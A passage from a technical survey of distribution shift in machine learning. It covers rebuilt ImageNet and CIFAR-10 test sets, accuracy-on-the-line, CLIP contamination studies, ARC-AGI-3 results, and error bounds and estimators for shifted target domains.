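A model can lose more than ten percentage points of accuracy on new data even when people try hard to keep the domain the same. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, measured this by rebuilding the test sets of two standard image collections. ImageNet has over a million training photographs of a thousand kinds of objects, and CIFAR-10 has tiny pictures in ten classes. Researchers had compared their models on the same test images for almost ten years, so it was unclear how accurate the models would be on new ones.

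### Rebuilding a test set

Recht and colleagues repeated the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they searched the photo site Flickr again, used only pictures uploaded in a similar period, and hired workers on the same crowdwork site to check the labels. For CIFAR-10, they went back to the larger collection that the original pictures came from, and two of them did the labelling. The new test sets had 10,000 and 2,000 images. They then ran existing models on them, including these:

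| Model | Original test set | New test set | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet: best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Every model lost accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 model had the smallest loss in the table, but its error rate still almost tripled, from 1.6 to 4.5 percent.

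Chance can't explain losses of this size, because with 10,000 images the measured accuracy is usually within a point of the true one. A more plausible suspect is the reuse of the old test sets. Researchers had tuned their models on them for years, so the old scores might have been too high. But then the newest models, which had gone through the most tuning, should have lost the most, and they lost the least. On ImageNet, the results of all the models lie close to the line

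new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

so each point gained on the old test set was worth 1.11 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10 it was worth 1.69.

Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images are slightly harder. They recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest images from their pool of candidates. Inputs that the models were always bad at have become more common, as in the private mailbox with more newsletters. People do about equally well on the old and new CIFAR-10 images, so the new ones seem to be harder only for models.

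Some later models lose less. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the web. The model can classify a photograph by comparing it with the class names, without training on ImageNet. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2023) lists CLIP's accuracy as 63.4 percent on the original ImageNet test set and 56.0 percent on the rebuilt one, usually called ImageNetV2. The loss is 7.4 points, while the line above predicts about 13 for a model with that original accuracy.

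Neither test set comes from CLIP's source domain, which may be why the loss is smaller. A CLIP model that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained on 200 million web images lost 8.0 points from the old test set to the new one. Adding ImageNet's own training images to the training data raised accuracy by 6.5 points on the old test set but only 5.5 on the new one, so the loss grew to 9.0 points.

### Source and target accuracy on one line

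The linear relationship found with rebuilt ImageNet test sets also appeared under other kinds of shift. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large networks, and compared each model's source accuracy with its accuracy after various shifts.

One group of shifts was artificial. CIFAR-10-C consists of the CIFAR-10 test images after 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, changed brightness and random noise, which alter the pixels but not the objects or their labels. Other shifts came from real applications. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects such shifts into a benchmark. In one of its tasks, a model trains on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and has to classify images from 2016 to 2018. In another, it has to recognise animals in pictures from automatic cameras at locations that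 were not in the training data.

Miller and colleagues plotted one point per model, with source accuracy on one axis and target accuracy on the other. They put both axes on the probit scale, which converts an accuracy into the point on a bell curve with that share of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1, and 97.7 percent becomes 2. On this scale, the points for most shifts formed a nearly straight line. The R² in the table is the share of the variation in target accuracy that the line explains.

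| Shift | R² | Number of models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a rebuilt test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 to the same images with fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| Satellite images to later years | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras to new places, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras to new places, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

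A high R² means that a model's accuracy on the shifted data can be predicted closely from its accuracy on the source data, even if the loss is large. The line for ImageNetV2 explains nearly all the variation, but every model on it that Recht and colleagues tested lost more than ten points. Larger models, longer training and more source data moved the CIFAR-10 models along their line but not above it, even when the training sets ranged from 1 to 80 percent of the original data.

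A developer without target labels can choose the model with the highest source accuracy, because it will probably do better in the target too. The bounds on target error don't imply this rule, since they allow any of the models to have the lowest target error.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why a line might appear. Suppose the inputs of two equally common classes form two round clouds in a space with d features, centred at μ and −μ, with spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier measures each input along one direction. If the centre μ has length s along that direction, the classifier's accuracy on the probit scale is z = s/σ. In the target, the centre shrinks by a factor α and also moves by a distance β in a random direction, while the spread becomes γσ. The new value is

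z(target) = (α/γ) · z(source) + (β/γσ) · t

where t is the part of the random move that falls along the classifier's own direction. A random direction in a space with many features is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, so t is typically about 1/√d, or 0.01 with 10,000 features. Without that last term, every linear classifier falls on one line with slope α/γ. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a source accuracy of 80 percent becomes a target accuracy of 72, 95 percent becomes 88, and 99 percent becomes 95.

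Real images don't form round clouds, and most of the tested models were not linear. The calculation still shows that a line requires a shift unrelated to the particular models tested.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) compares how often two networks agree in the source with how often they agree in the target. Across pairs of networks, these rates also tend to fall on a line, and its slope is close to that of the accuracy line where the accuracies correlate strongly. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer with a few models and a batch of unlabelled target inputs could estimate the accuracy line, if one exists.

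### Effective robustness

Researchers can also use the line to tell whether a method makes models less sensitive to a shift. A new model with high target accuracy may simply be more accurate overall, and lose as much as any other model with the same source accuracy. Effective robustness is a model's target accuracy minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its source accuracy. Researchers fit the line to models trained only on source data. On the ImageNet line above, for example, a model with 70 percent source accuracy should reach 57.5 percent on ImageNetV2. If it reaches 62 percent, its effective robustness is 4.5 percentage points.

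Pretraining is the obvious candidate for raising effective robustness. A developer trains a network on a large general collection, then continues training it, or fine-tunes it, on the source data. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet had higher accuracy in both domains on all three tasks. For CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, however, those networks fell on the same line as networks without pretraining, so their effective robustness was about zero. For the wildlife cameras, they followed a different line. One conjecture is that this happened because ImageNet shows animals from many angles, while the wildlife cameras have fixed views. Satellite images are all taken from directly above, so training on other angles would help little.

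Fine-tuning may also undo part of the benefit of pretraining. Miller and colleagues cite concurrent work in which pretrained models gained accuracy during fine-tuning but lost effective robustness. When they applied ImageNet models to CIFAR-10 without training on any CIFAR-10 images, accuracy still fell on a rebuilt test set, but by less than the line predicts. Part of the usual loss therefore seems to come from training on the source data, and the rest from the new images being harder.

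### Where the line breaks

Source and target accuracy had no linear relationship in another WILDS task, in which a model decides from an image whether a small patch of breast tissue contains a tumour. The target images come from a hospital that is absent from the training data, and hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Among the models that Miller and colleagues trained from scratch, those with 95 percent source accuracy had target accuracies ranging from about 50 percent, which is chance level, to 95 percent. The variation remained when they averaged each model over ten training runs. Pretraining on ImageNet did not make the relationship more linear. Strong data augmentation, which trains models on randomly altered copies of the images, reduced the variation but didn't remove it.

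A test on the original hospitals' images alone therefore can't show whether such a model will work at the new one.

Random noise also weakens the relationship. When Miller and colleagues added independent noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44. When the noise instead had the same correlations between pixels as the images, R² rose to 0.93. This agrees with their model of round clouds, in which the relationship stays linear if the spread grows by the same factor in every direction, but not if the shape of the clouds changes. The trends were more linear on corrupted ImageNet images than on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, for reasons the researchers leave open.

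Source and target accuracy can even be negatively correlated. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen when the training data contains both wrong labels and nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. A model may use these features to memorise the wrong labels. This does little damage while the features behave as they did in training, but it can cause many errors when they change. Shortcut features can have the same effect by crowding out the more complicated features that a model should use. When the correlation is negative, a developer who picks the model with the best source accuracy gets one of the worst for the target. For a linear classifier, Sanyal and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the target error under certain conditions on the noise and the nuisance features.

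An opponent can deliberately break the line relating source and target accuracy. In the model of round clouds, t was small because the move was random. Someone who knows the classifier can choose a move directly against it, which makes t equal to −1 instead of about 0.01 in size. With β = 0.5 and σ = 1, the classifier with 95 percent source accuracy then falls to 74 percent in the target instead of 88. The same move may hardly affect another classifier with the same source accuracy, so source accuracy no longer predicts how classifiers rank in the target. The experiments with thousands of models provide little evidence about this case, because nobody chose the shifts in them to hurt a particular model.

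### Causal features in tables of data

All the experiments described so far used images. Many practical models use tables instead, for instance to predict someone's income or health from a few dozen facts about them. If causal relations are the stable ones, a model that uses only features that influence the outcome should transfer better.

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt tested this question on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covered several domains, so they could train a model in one and test it in another. For each task, they compared models that used only the features they had selected as causes of the outcome with models that used all the features.

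The models with all the features were more accurate in every task, in both the source and target domains. Nastl and Hardt also found that the drop in accuracy between domains was no smaller for the causal models. Specialised causal learning methods did no better than ordinary training on the causal features. Algorithms that try to discover the causal features from data either failed to run or chose features that worked no better than the hand-picked ones. According to Nastl and Hardt, these findings hold even if some features are in the wrong category.

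*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) objects that several of the chosen causal features show concept shift. For example, education may influence income by different amounts in different places, so a model that relies on it will transfer badly even though the causal link is real. Some of the other features had a stable relation to the outcome without causing it, so leaving them out reduced accuracy in both domains. If this is right, the assumptions of the causal approach did not hold in these datasets, and the experiment does not test how the approach performs when they do.

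The objection seems right in theory, but it doesn't help a developer who has only source data and can't tell which causal relations are stable. In the 16 tasks, knowing what causes the outcome was not enough. Kostin and colleagues' method avoids this problem by using a few target labels to choose the features.

### Does broad training data remove the problem?

Networks trained on ImageNet photographs do badly on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches of the objects in ImageNet, and on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of them. CLIP does far better on both than its accuracy on photographs would predict, so its effective robustness is very high. This may be because it trained on similar images, rather than because very broad training data makes models robust, as the results seemed to show. CLIP's training images came from the whole web, which has plenty of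 sketches, and some of them might be the test images.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this explanation in a 2023 study. They found that LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, contained near-duplicates of 3.1 percent of the test sketches, compared with 0.04 percent for ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION recognised about 69 percent of the sketches that had a near-duplicate there, and 35 percent of those without any similar image.

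For each test sketch, they then found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every web image that resembled the sketch more closely than that picture did. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million training images. Retraining on the rest lowered accuracy on the sketches from 50.2 to 44.8 percent. The same procedure for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy there from 72.9 to 69.5 percent. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on photographs as the retrained model, would get about 14 percent of the sketches right, so the similar images explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

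However, the deletion left many sketches in the training data. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed sketches that looked much like it, but the model could still learn what sketches look like from sketches of cats and horses. Mayilvahanan and colleagues pointed this out and did not claim to have measured accuracy on a domain the model had never seen.

Several of the same researchers took that step a year later in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural images, renditions or ambiguous cases, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. At least 6.4 percent of the images left after the 2023 deletion were renditions. They then built a training set of 57 million natural images, removed photographs from the rendition test sets and renditions from the photograph test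 sets, and compared the training set with others of the same size.

| Training set of 57 million images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained with them, but no less accurate on photographs. The ratio between the two models' accuracy on renditions was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs did not close the gap. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion" of generalisation to new domains.

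The true loss may be slightly larger, because the classifier that picked the natural images was right about 98 percent of the time in validation, so up to about a million of the 57 million images could be something else. Still, 17.8 percent is well above chance, and models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. Some of what a network learns from photographs carries over, but it has to train on drawings to get most of its accuracy on them.

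The two studies are compatible, since the first shows that a model doesn't need near-copies of its test images and the second shows that it does need other images from the same domain. Broad training data therefore helps mostly by including the target domains, which makes them source domains. This works well for a developer who wants to classify sketches, and the training set needs relatively few renditions. They made up only an estimated 8 to 14 percent of the random web images, not counting ambiguous ones, yet a model trained on the random images did nearly as well as one trained on the set with 13 million renditions. Broad data doesn't help with a domain that is not on the web, or one that someone creates after the training data were collected.

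### Environments that are new to the model

Nobody outside the companies can sort the training data of current commercial models in this way. Outsiders can instead build tests that did not exist when the models were trained and keep them private. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of general reasoning, did this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by trial what the controls do and how to win. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the games as avoiding words, numbers and similarities to existing video games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two had to complete it for it to be included. There are 25 public games and two private sets of 55. The private games are harder and were designed to have little in common with the public ones.

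The scores measure efficiency. If people need h actions for a level and the model needs a, the model scores (h/a)², so a model that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25 percent for that level. Later levels count more. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the semi-private set, 0.50 percent. A model could get about that score by completing only the first of five levels in four of the 55 games, using as many actions as people need.

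In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the same private set. The test used the Standard harness, software that connects the model to the game and lets every company's model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8 percent under the same conditions, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

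These results suggest that models can handle some domains they have not trained on. If the private games are as unfamiliar as their designers intended, a current model can work out most of them from scratch. But CLIP gets only one attempt at each sketch, while a model playing ARC-AGI-3 can try an action, see the result and change its plan. It therefore collects data from the target domain before it has to succeed there. A high score shows fast adaptation with feedback, which is closer to retraining than to using a fixed model on new inputs.

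The games in ARC-AGI-3 may also be less new to the models than they seem. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this was true of the tasks in its two earlier benchmarks, where the private tasks were similar to the public ones. A developer could have a model generate millions of similar tasks, check the solutions automatically and train on them until the training data densely covered the domain. As evidence, the foundation cites a reasoning trace in which Gemini 3 used the benchmark's code for colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. The foundation made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones to prevent this, but no one can tell from the published scores how many similar games a company may have generated for training.

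Scores on the public games are much weaker evidence. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports almost perfect results on all 25 public games, with models that included GPT-5.6 Sol. That model was released after the games, and the paper says it may have learned about them in training. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the private set, but the gap doesn't measure shift, because the private games are harder and the paper's coding agents had better tools.

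Tools built for known games also transfer unevenly. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to write supporting software for three public games and then tried it on the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent with this software in a variant of one game, but in another it scored 0 with or without the software.

Part of GPT-6 Astra's remaining loss came from how it was tested. ARC Prize also ran it with a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. At the "high" reasoning setting, the score was 54.8 percent with the first harness and 99.9 percent with the second. The games and the model were the same, so most of the points it had missed at that setting seem to have depended on the information it retained between moves.

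## Whether the theory predicts the measured losses

Researchers needed target labels to measure the accuracy losses on rebuilt test sets, sketches and images from new hospitals. A developer would rather predict the loss before anyone has labelled target data. The classical bound for this uses the source error, the divergence D and the joint error λ. The developer can measure the source error and estimate D without target labels.

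### Distance and loss between product categories

Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007), in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, ran an early test on online reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews from each category. They trained a classifier to tell positive from negative reviews in one category and used it in another. The loss in accuracy correlated well with the proxy A-distance, which measures how well a classifier can tell the two categories apart. According to the summary in *Data Selection Strategies for Multi-Domain Sentiment Analysis* (2017), classifiers transferred well between electronics and kitchen appliances and less well between books and electronics.

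Four categories make only six pairs, though. With six independent points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and these pairs aren't independent, because each category appears in three of them. The distance between two categories is also the same in both directions, but the loss can differ depending on which category the classifier was trained on. Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira suggest using the distance to choose a few categories to label, so that the resulting classifiers transfer well to many others. This requires the distance only to rank the categories correctly, not to predict how many points of accuracy a classifier will lose.

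Another way to test the theory is to lower the divergence deliberately and see whether accuracy improves. Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019) did this in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Distribution Matching* for models that have to work on unseen domains. They show that if an unseen domain is a mixture of the source domains and the correct labels stay the same, its error is at most the weighted average of the source errors plus the largest divergence between any two sources. Their method trains features that reduce this divergence, and they report better results than several earlier methods.

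But the bound does not explain the improvement in this case, because the error on a mixture is exactly the weighted average of the errors on its parts. The spam filter has an error of 4.7 percent on corporate mail and 10.4 percent on private mail, so its error on an equal mixture is 7.55 percent, however different the two mailboxes are. Here ε is slack in the bound, so lowering it tightens the guarantee without reducing the filter's actual error.

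*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared ordinary training with eight methods designed for unseen domains, several of which align the features of the source domains. It tested all nine under the same conditions on seven image collections. Ordinary training did as well as the best of the others, with an average accuracy of 67.0 percent, and beat the results in earlier papers. Some of the gains in those papers may therefore have come from comparisons with poorly tuned ordinary training. The results are consistent with the classical bound, because a method that lowers the distance D may raise λ, so a developer can't count on a smaller distance to make a model more accurate.

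### Why the classical bound is usually too loose

Ben-David and colleagues measured a proxy A-distance of 1.796 in the earlier comparison of financial news with biomedical abstracts. The bound adds half of this distance, so it is about 90 percent before we add the source error or λ. They used a linear classifier on words, and a deep network can usually separate two domains better. A network that can recognise tissue in MRI images can probably also learn which scanner produced them, from slight differences in contrast or noise. If it assigns 1 percent of the images to the wrong scanner, half the distance adds 98 percentage points to the bound, even if those differences don't affect how well anyone can recognise the tissue.

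Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, point out that the classical bound covers every rule in the class and also allows for the worst possible target. But in their experiments, nobody chose the target to make the model fail. Even with better estimates of D, the bound would still include λ, which a developer can't measure without target labels.

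### Estimates from confidence and from agreement

Many practitioners skip the bound and estimate accuracy from the model's own outputs. A classifier usually reports a confidence with each prediction, and the simplest method uses the average confidence on target inputs as the accuracy estimate. If the filter's confidence on private mail averages 92 percent, its estimated error is 8 percent. Another method subtracts the drop in average confidence from source to target from the source accuracy.

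A third method uses a confidence threshold. The filter classifies 95.3 percent of corporate messages correctly, so the developer picks the confidence level that 95.3 percent of those messages exceed. If only 89 percent of the private messages exceed it, the estimated error on private mail is 11 percent.

All these methods assume that confidence relates to correctness in the target much as it does in the source. Rosenfeld and Garg note that this assumption often fails for deep networks, even when their confidence matches their accuracy on the source. A shortcut can defeat the methods completely. The filter that relies on the company footer may be fully confident each time it flags a private message. The methods then estimate its error as close to zero, while its true error is 80 percent. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking* (2022) describes the same weakness in a score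 that rewards confident predictions, since a model can score well by confidently putting every input in the same class.

The same paper describes a score that uses importance-weighted errors on held-out source examples instead of confidence. The score assumes covariate shift and enough overlap between the domains. It has no upper limit and can become very large in practice.

Estimates of target accuracy based on agreement between models, such as the one in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, rely on a linear relation between source and target accuracy. They also fail when all the models make the same mistake. Ten filters that all classify messages by the footer agree about every message in both mailboxes, so measuring their agreement does not reveal that anything has changed.

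### Bounding the error of one model

Rosenfeld and Garg look for a cautious upper limit instead of the best estimate. Write T(h, g) and S(h, g) again for how often two rules disagree in the target and in the source. The disagreement discrepancy is

Δ(h, g) = T(h, g) − S(h, g)

If g is the true labelling, the two terms are the model's target and source errors, so

T(h) = S(h) + Δ(h, truth)

This is exact, but the developer doesn't know the true labels in the target. So the developer trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs as much as possible. If the true labelling has no larger discrepancy with the model than the critic does, then

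T(h) ≤ S(h) + Δ(h, critic)

Zhang and colleagues' disparity discrepancy uses the same search for one opposing rule, but their bound also contains λ. Rosenfeld and Garg replace λ with an assumption that at least one simple labelling that fits the source data would give the model an error at least as high as the true labels do. They acknowledge that this assumption is equivalent to their bound, apart from sampling error, but a developer can judge whether it is plausible.

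The assumption can hold even when the true labelling is outside the critic's class. In the earlier example, the inputs lie on [0, 1] and [0.5, 1.5] and the label is 1 between 0.5 and 1.2, so no single threshold is right everywhere, but the assumption still holds. The learned threshold at 0.5 has a target error of 0.3. With a critic at 1.5, Δ is 0.5, so the new bound is 0.5, compared with 0.8 for the classical one.

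For finite samples, with n source and m target examples held out from training the critic, the bound needs an extra term:

√( (n + 4m) · ln(1/δ) / 2nm )

This term does not depend on the VC dimension, because the developer fixes the model and the critic before using the held-out examples. With 10,000 examples from each domain and δ = 0.05, it is 2.7 percentage points. The corresponding term in the classical bound was 57 points for a filter with only nine features.

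Rosenfeld and Garg tested this on 11 image collections. Their critics were linear classifiers that took either the network's features or its final class scores as input. They set δ to 0.01. In the table, an estimate "held" if the true error did not exceed it. The fourth confidence method compares the model's target predictions with the class frequencies in the source.

| Method | Average distance from the true error | Held, ordinary features | Held, adversarially aligned features |
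|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% | 2% |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 points | 17% | 2% |
| Confidence threshold | 6.7 points | 30% | 18% |
| Confidence and class frequencies | 6.9 points | 26% | 18% |
| Critic on all features | 28.1 points | 100% | 100% |
| Critic on class scores | 15.0 points | 99% | 75% |
| Critic on class scores, no sampling term | 8.3 points | 76% | 42% |

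The average distances are for ordinary features. The confidence methods come closer to the true error, but they usually underestimate it, and by more as the true error rises. The critic on class scores almost always gives a valid limit, but that limit is about 15 points too high on average. Some of that excess comes from small samples. One target set had only 68 images, for which the sampling term alone is at least 18 points.

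An estimate of 100 percent error would also always hold, so a fair comparison should include more cautious versions of the confidence methods. Rosenfeld and Garg adjusted these methods on all but one of the image collections so that their estimates held as often as required, then tested them on the remaining one. The adjusted estimates came somewhat close to the required rate but did not reach it, and they were further from the true error than the critic's.

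The developer can tighten the bound by giving the critic fewer features, but with too few, the critic can't find the labelling that matters. If the critic takes much longer to agree with the model on the source, that may be a sign that it has too few features. A weak training method can also keep the critic from finding that labelling. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that the smooth losses used to train critics don't always lead to the largest disagreement, even with unlimited data. The bound can then be too low even though a suitable critic exists.

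The bound fails under adversarial alignment because this method trains the features to make the two domains indistinguishable. In Zhao and colleagues' example with reversed labels, source and target features have the same distribution, so the discrepancy is zero for every critic. The model's source error is also zero, so the bound is 0 percent apart from the sampling term, but the true target error is 100 percent. Concept shift can make the bound fail even without alignment, because a change in the user's definition of spam changes neither the mail nor the bound.

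As with the accuracy lines, nobody designed the shifts in these experiments to hurt a particular model. The high success rate therefore gives little reason to trust the bound against an opponent who chooses the target.

### Measuring two shifts by optimal transport

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) separates a change in the inputs from a change in the labels. This is difficult when some target inputs never occur in the source, because they have no source labels to compare with. So the paper uses optimal transport, which pairs source inputs with target inputs so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible. The covariate shift is that average distance, and the concept shift is the average difference between the partners' labels.

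Suppose the loss changes by at most a for each unit that an input moves, and by at most b for each unit of change in the correct label. Then

T(h) ≤ S(h) + a · (covariate shift) + b · (concept shift)

In the example with inputs on [0, 1] and [0.5, 1.5], one best pairing moves every source input 0.5 to the right. Another leaves those above 0.5 where they are and moves the rest 1 to the right. Both have an average distance of 0.5, but 80 percent of the pairs in the first have different labels, compared with 20 percent in the second. Chen and Xia therefore add a term that favours spread-out pairings and makes the best pairing unique. The covariate shift then includes both this term and the distance.

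In this example, every pairing gives a concept shift of at least 20 percent, because the label 1 is 20 percentage points more common in the target, even though no input has changed its label. Because the new measure compares neighbouring inputs, it can give a nonzero concept shift where there is only covariate shift under the usual definition.

The method needs labelled examples from both domains, so it can help explain a loss of accuracy but can't predict one before the examples are labelled. It also assumes that the model's loss changes gradually as inputs move. If a model's score rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.01, the constant *a* can be 100, and a covariate shift of 0.05 then adds 5 to the bound. This makes the bound useless, because the error can't exceed 1. Making every photograph brighter can also make the bound useless, because it moves each input a long way in pixel values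 but may not make the model less accurate.

### Learners that can refuse

Instead of giving a number for every target, a learner could certify some targets and refuse the rest. Researchers call this testable learning with distribution shift. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives the standard definition. The learner receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, and either outputs a model or rejects. With probability at least 1 − δ, it has to meet two conditions:

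- If it accepts, the model's target error is at most λ + opt + ε, where opt is the lowest source error in the class and ε is a chosen tolerance.
- If the inputs have the same distribution in both domains, it accepts.

The second condition rules out a learner that always rejects, but the learner may still reject a harmless shift. For example, it may reject the move to a mailbox with only ordinary correspondence, even though the filter's error falls there, so a rejection is not evidence of a loss.

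Acceptance doesn't guarantee a low error either, because the error limit still includes λ. For example, if the user redefines spam but the mail stays the same, the second condition forces the learner to accept. The known efficient methods allow any target, but they also depend on assumptions about the source inputs, such as that they follow a bell curve.

Even without a shift, the standard guarantee is weak because, like the classical bound, it includes the best rule's error three times. If that error is 20 percent, the guarantee gives a limit of 60 percent plus ε, while ordinary learning theory gives a limit of 20 percent plus ε.

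Stavropoulos removes opt from the limit with a new quantity, the shift multiaccuracy error. For a model h, it is the largest value, over all rules f in the class, of

T(h, f) − S(f)

Here S(f) is the source error of f. The value is small if the model stays close, on target inputs, to every rule that does well on the source. For example, if f is wrong on 3 percent of the source, the model should disagree with it on little more than 3 percent of the target. Computing this requires no target labels. By the triangle inequality, the model's target error is at most its disagreement with the best joint rule plus that rule's own target error, which gives

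T(h) ≤ shift multiaccuracy error + λ

A learner that accepts only if the shift multiaccuracy error is at most ε therefore guarantees an error of at most λ + ε. In the example with 20 percent errors, this lowers the limit from 60 to 40 percent, ignoring ε.

The new condition also makes the learner reject when the source data don't determine the rule. In the earlier interval example, one interval ended at 1.0 and another beyond 1.5. Both had zero source error, but they disagreed on half of the target inputs. Any model must therefore disagree with at least one of them on a quarter or more of the target inputs, so its shift multiaccuracy error is at least 0.25. A learner with a smaller tolerance has to reject. Ordinary training would pick one of the intervals without warning.

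Stavropoulos proves a lower bound on the computing time needed for halfspaces, the linear rules that flag an input if a weighted sum of its d features exceeds a cutoff. When the source features follow a bell curve, this time grows at least like d^(c/ε) for some constant c, so halving ε squares the minimum. The best known method takes about d^(1/ε²) time, ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent.

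The lower bound covers statistical query algorithms, which learn from approximate averages over the data instead of individual examples. Many common methods, including gradient descent, work this way. Under these conditions, a developer may have enough data for a tight certificate and still be unable to compute it. Other algorithms, or source data with a more convenient structure, might avoid the problem.

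### What a practitioner can know without labels

A developer has good reason to check further if a classifier can tell the domains apart, if confidence falls, or if models disagree more often. For a model with ordinary features, a critic gives a limit that has usually held on natural shifts between image collections. None of these checks can detect a pure concept shift, so even if they all look normal, the developer still needs some reason to believe that the labels haven't changed.

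With a small random sample of target labels, the developer can measure the model's target error instead of relying on that belief. The model is already fixed, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly, as it did to the spam filter with one fixed rule. With 100 labels, there is at least a 99 percent chance that the target error is no more than 15 percentage points above the measured error. That margin is about the same as the critic's average overshoot on class scores, and it holds for any kind of shift, including concept shift. With 1,000 labels, the margin is 4.8 points. The bound applies only to the domain the sample came from, so the developer has to keep labelling if the target keeps changing.

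## What retraining costs: new labels, old data and the speed of change

A developer who labels target examples to measure a model's error can also train on them. The number of labels needed depends on how accurate the model has to be, how far the old data still apply, and how soon the target changes again.

### Mixing old and new data

Suppose the developer has m old labelled examples from the source and n new ones from the target, where n is much smaller than m. The new examples alone give an imprecise model, and the old ones may bias it. Ben-David and colleagues give the new data a total weight of α and the old data a weight of 1 − α, and pick the rule that minimises

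α · (error on the new examples) + (1 − α) · (error on the old examples)

Let h_T again be the rule in the class with the lowest target error, and write A for ½D + λ, the divergence term plus the joint error. If there are enough unlabelled examples to measure the divergence precisely, then with probability at least 1 − δ the trained rule h satisfies

T(h) ≤ T(h_T) + 4 · √( α²/n + (1 − α)²/m ) · √( 2d · ln(2(n + m + 1)) + 2 ln(8/δ) ) + 2(1 − α) · A

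The middle term is the sampling error. Each new example has weight α/n and each old one has weight (1 − α)/m, and Hoeffding's inequality for unequal weights then gives the first square root. The last term is the bias from the old data. For any rule, the weighted error differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)A, and the proof uses this bound twice, once for h and once for h_T.

To find the best α, Ben-David and colleagues drop the factor 4 and the logarithms, which leaves

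extra error ≈ 2√d · √( α²/n + (1 − α)²/m ) + 2(1 − α) · A

Write K for d/A². If n is at least K, the best α is 1, so the developer should drop the old data, however much there is. If n is smaller, the best weight is

α = n/(n + m) · [ 1 + m / √( K(n + m) − nm ) ]

K is the number of new labels needed to reduce their sampling error, √(d/n), to A. For d = 1,000 and A = 0.2, K is 25,000. The table shows the simplified formula's results for a million old examples.

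| New labels | Best weight on new data | Extra error, old data only | Extra error, new data only | Extra error, best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4% | 46 points | 89 points | 45 points |
| 20,000 | 28% | 46 points | 45 points | 42 points |
| 25,000 | 100% | 46 points | 40 points | 40 points |
| 100,000 | 100% | 46 points | 20 points | 20 points |

These figures show a pattern and are not guarantees, because the formula omits constants. With the theorem's constants and logarithms included, the developer would need about 3 million new labels, not 25,000, before dropping the old data gave a better bound. In the table, the best mix is never much better than the better of the two datasets alone.

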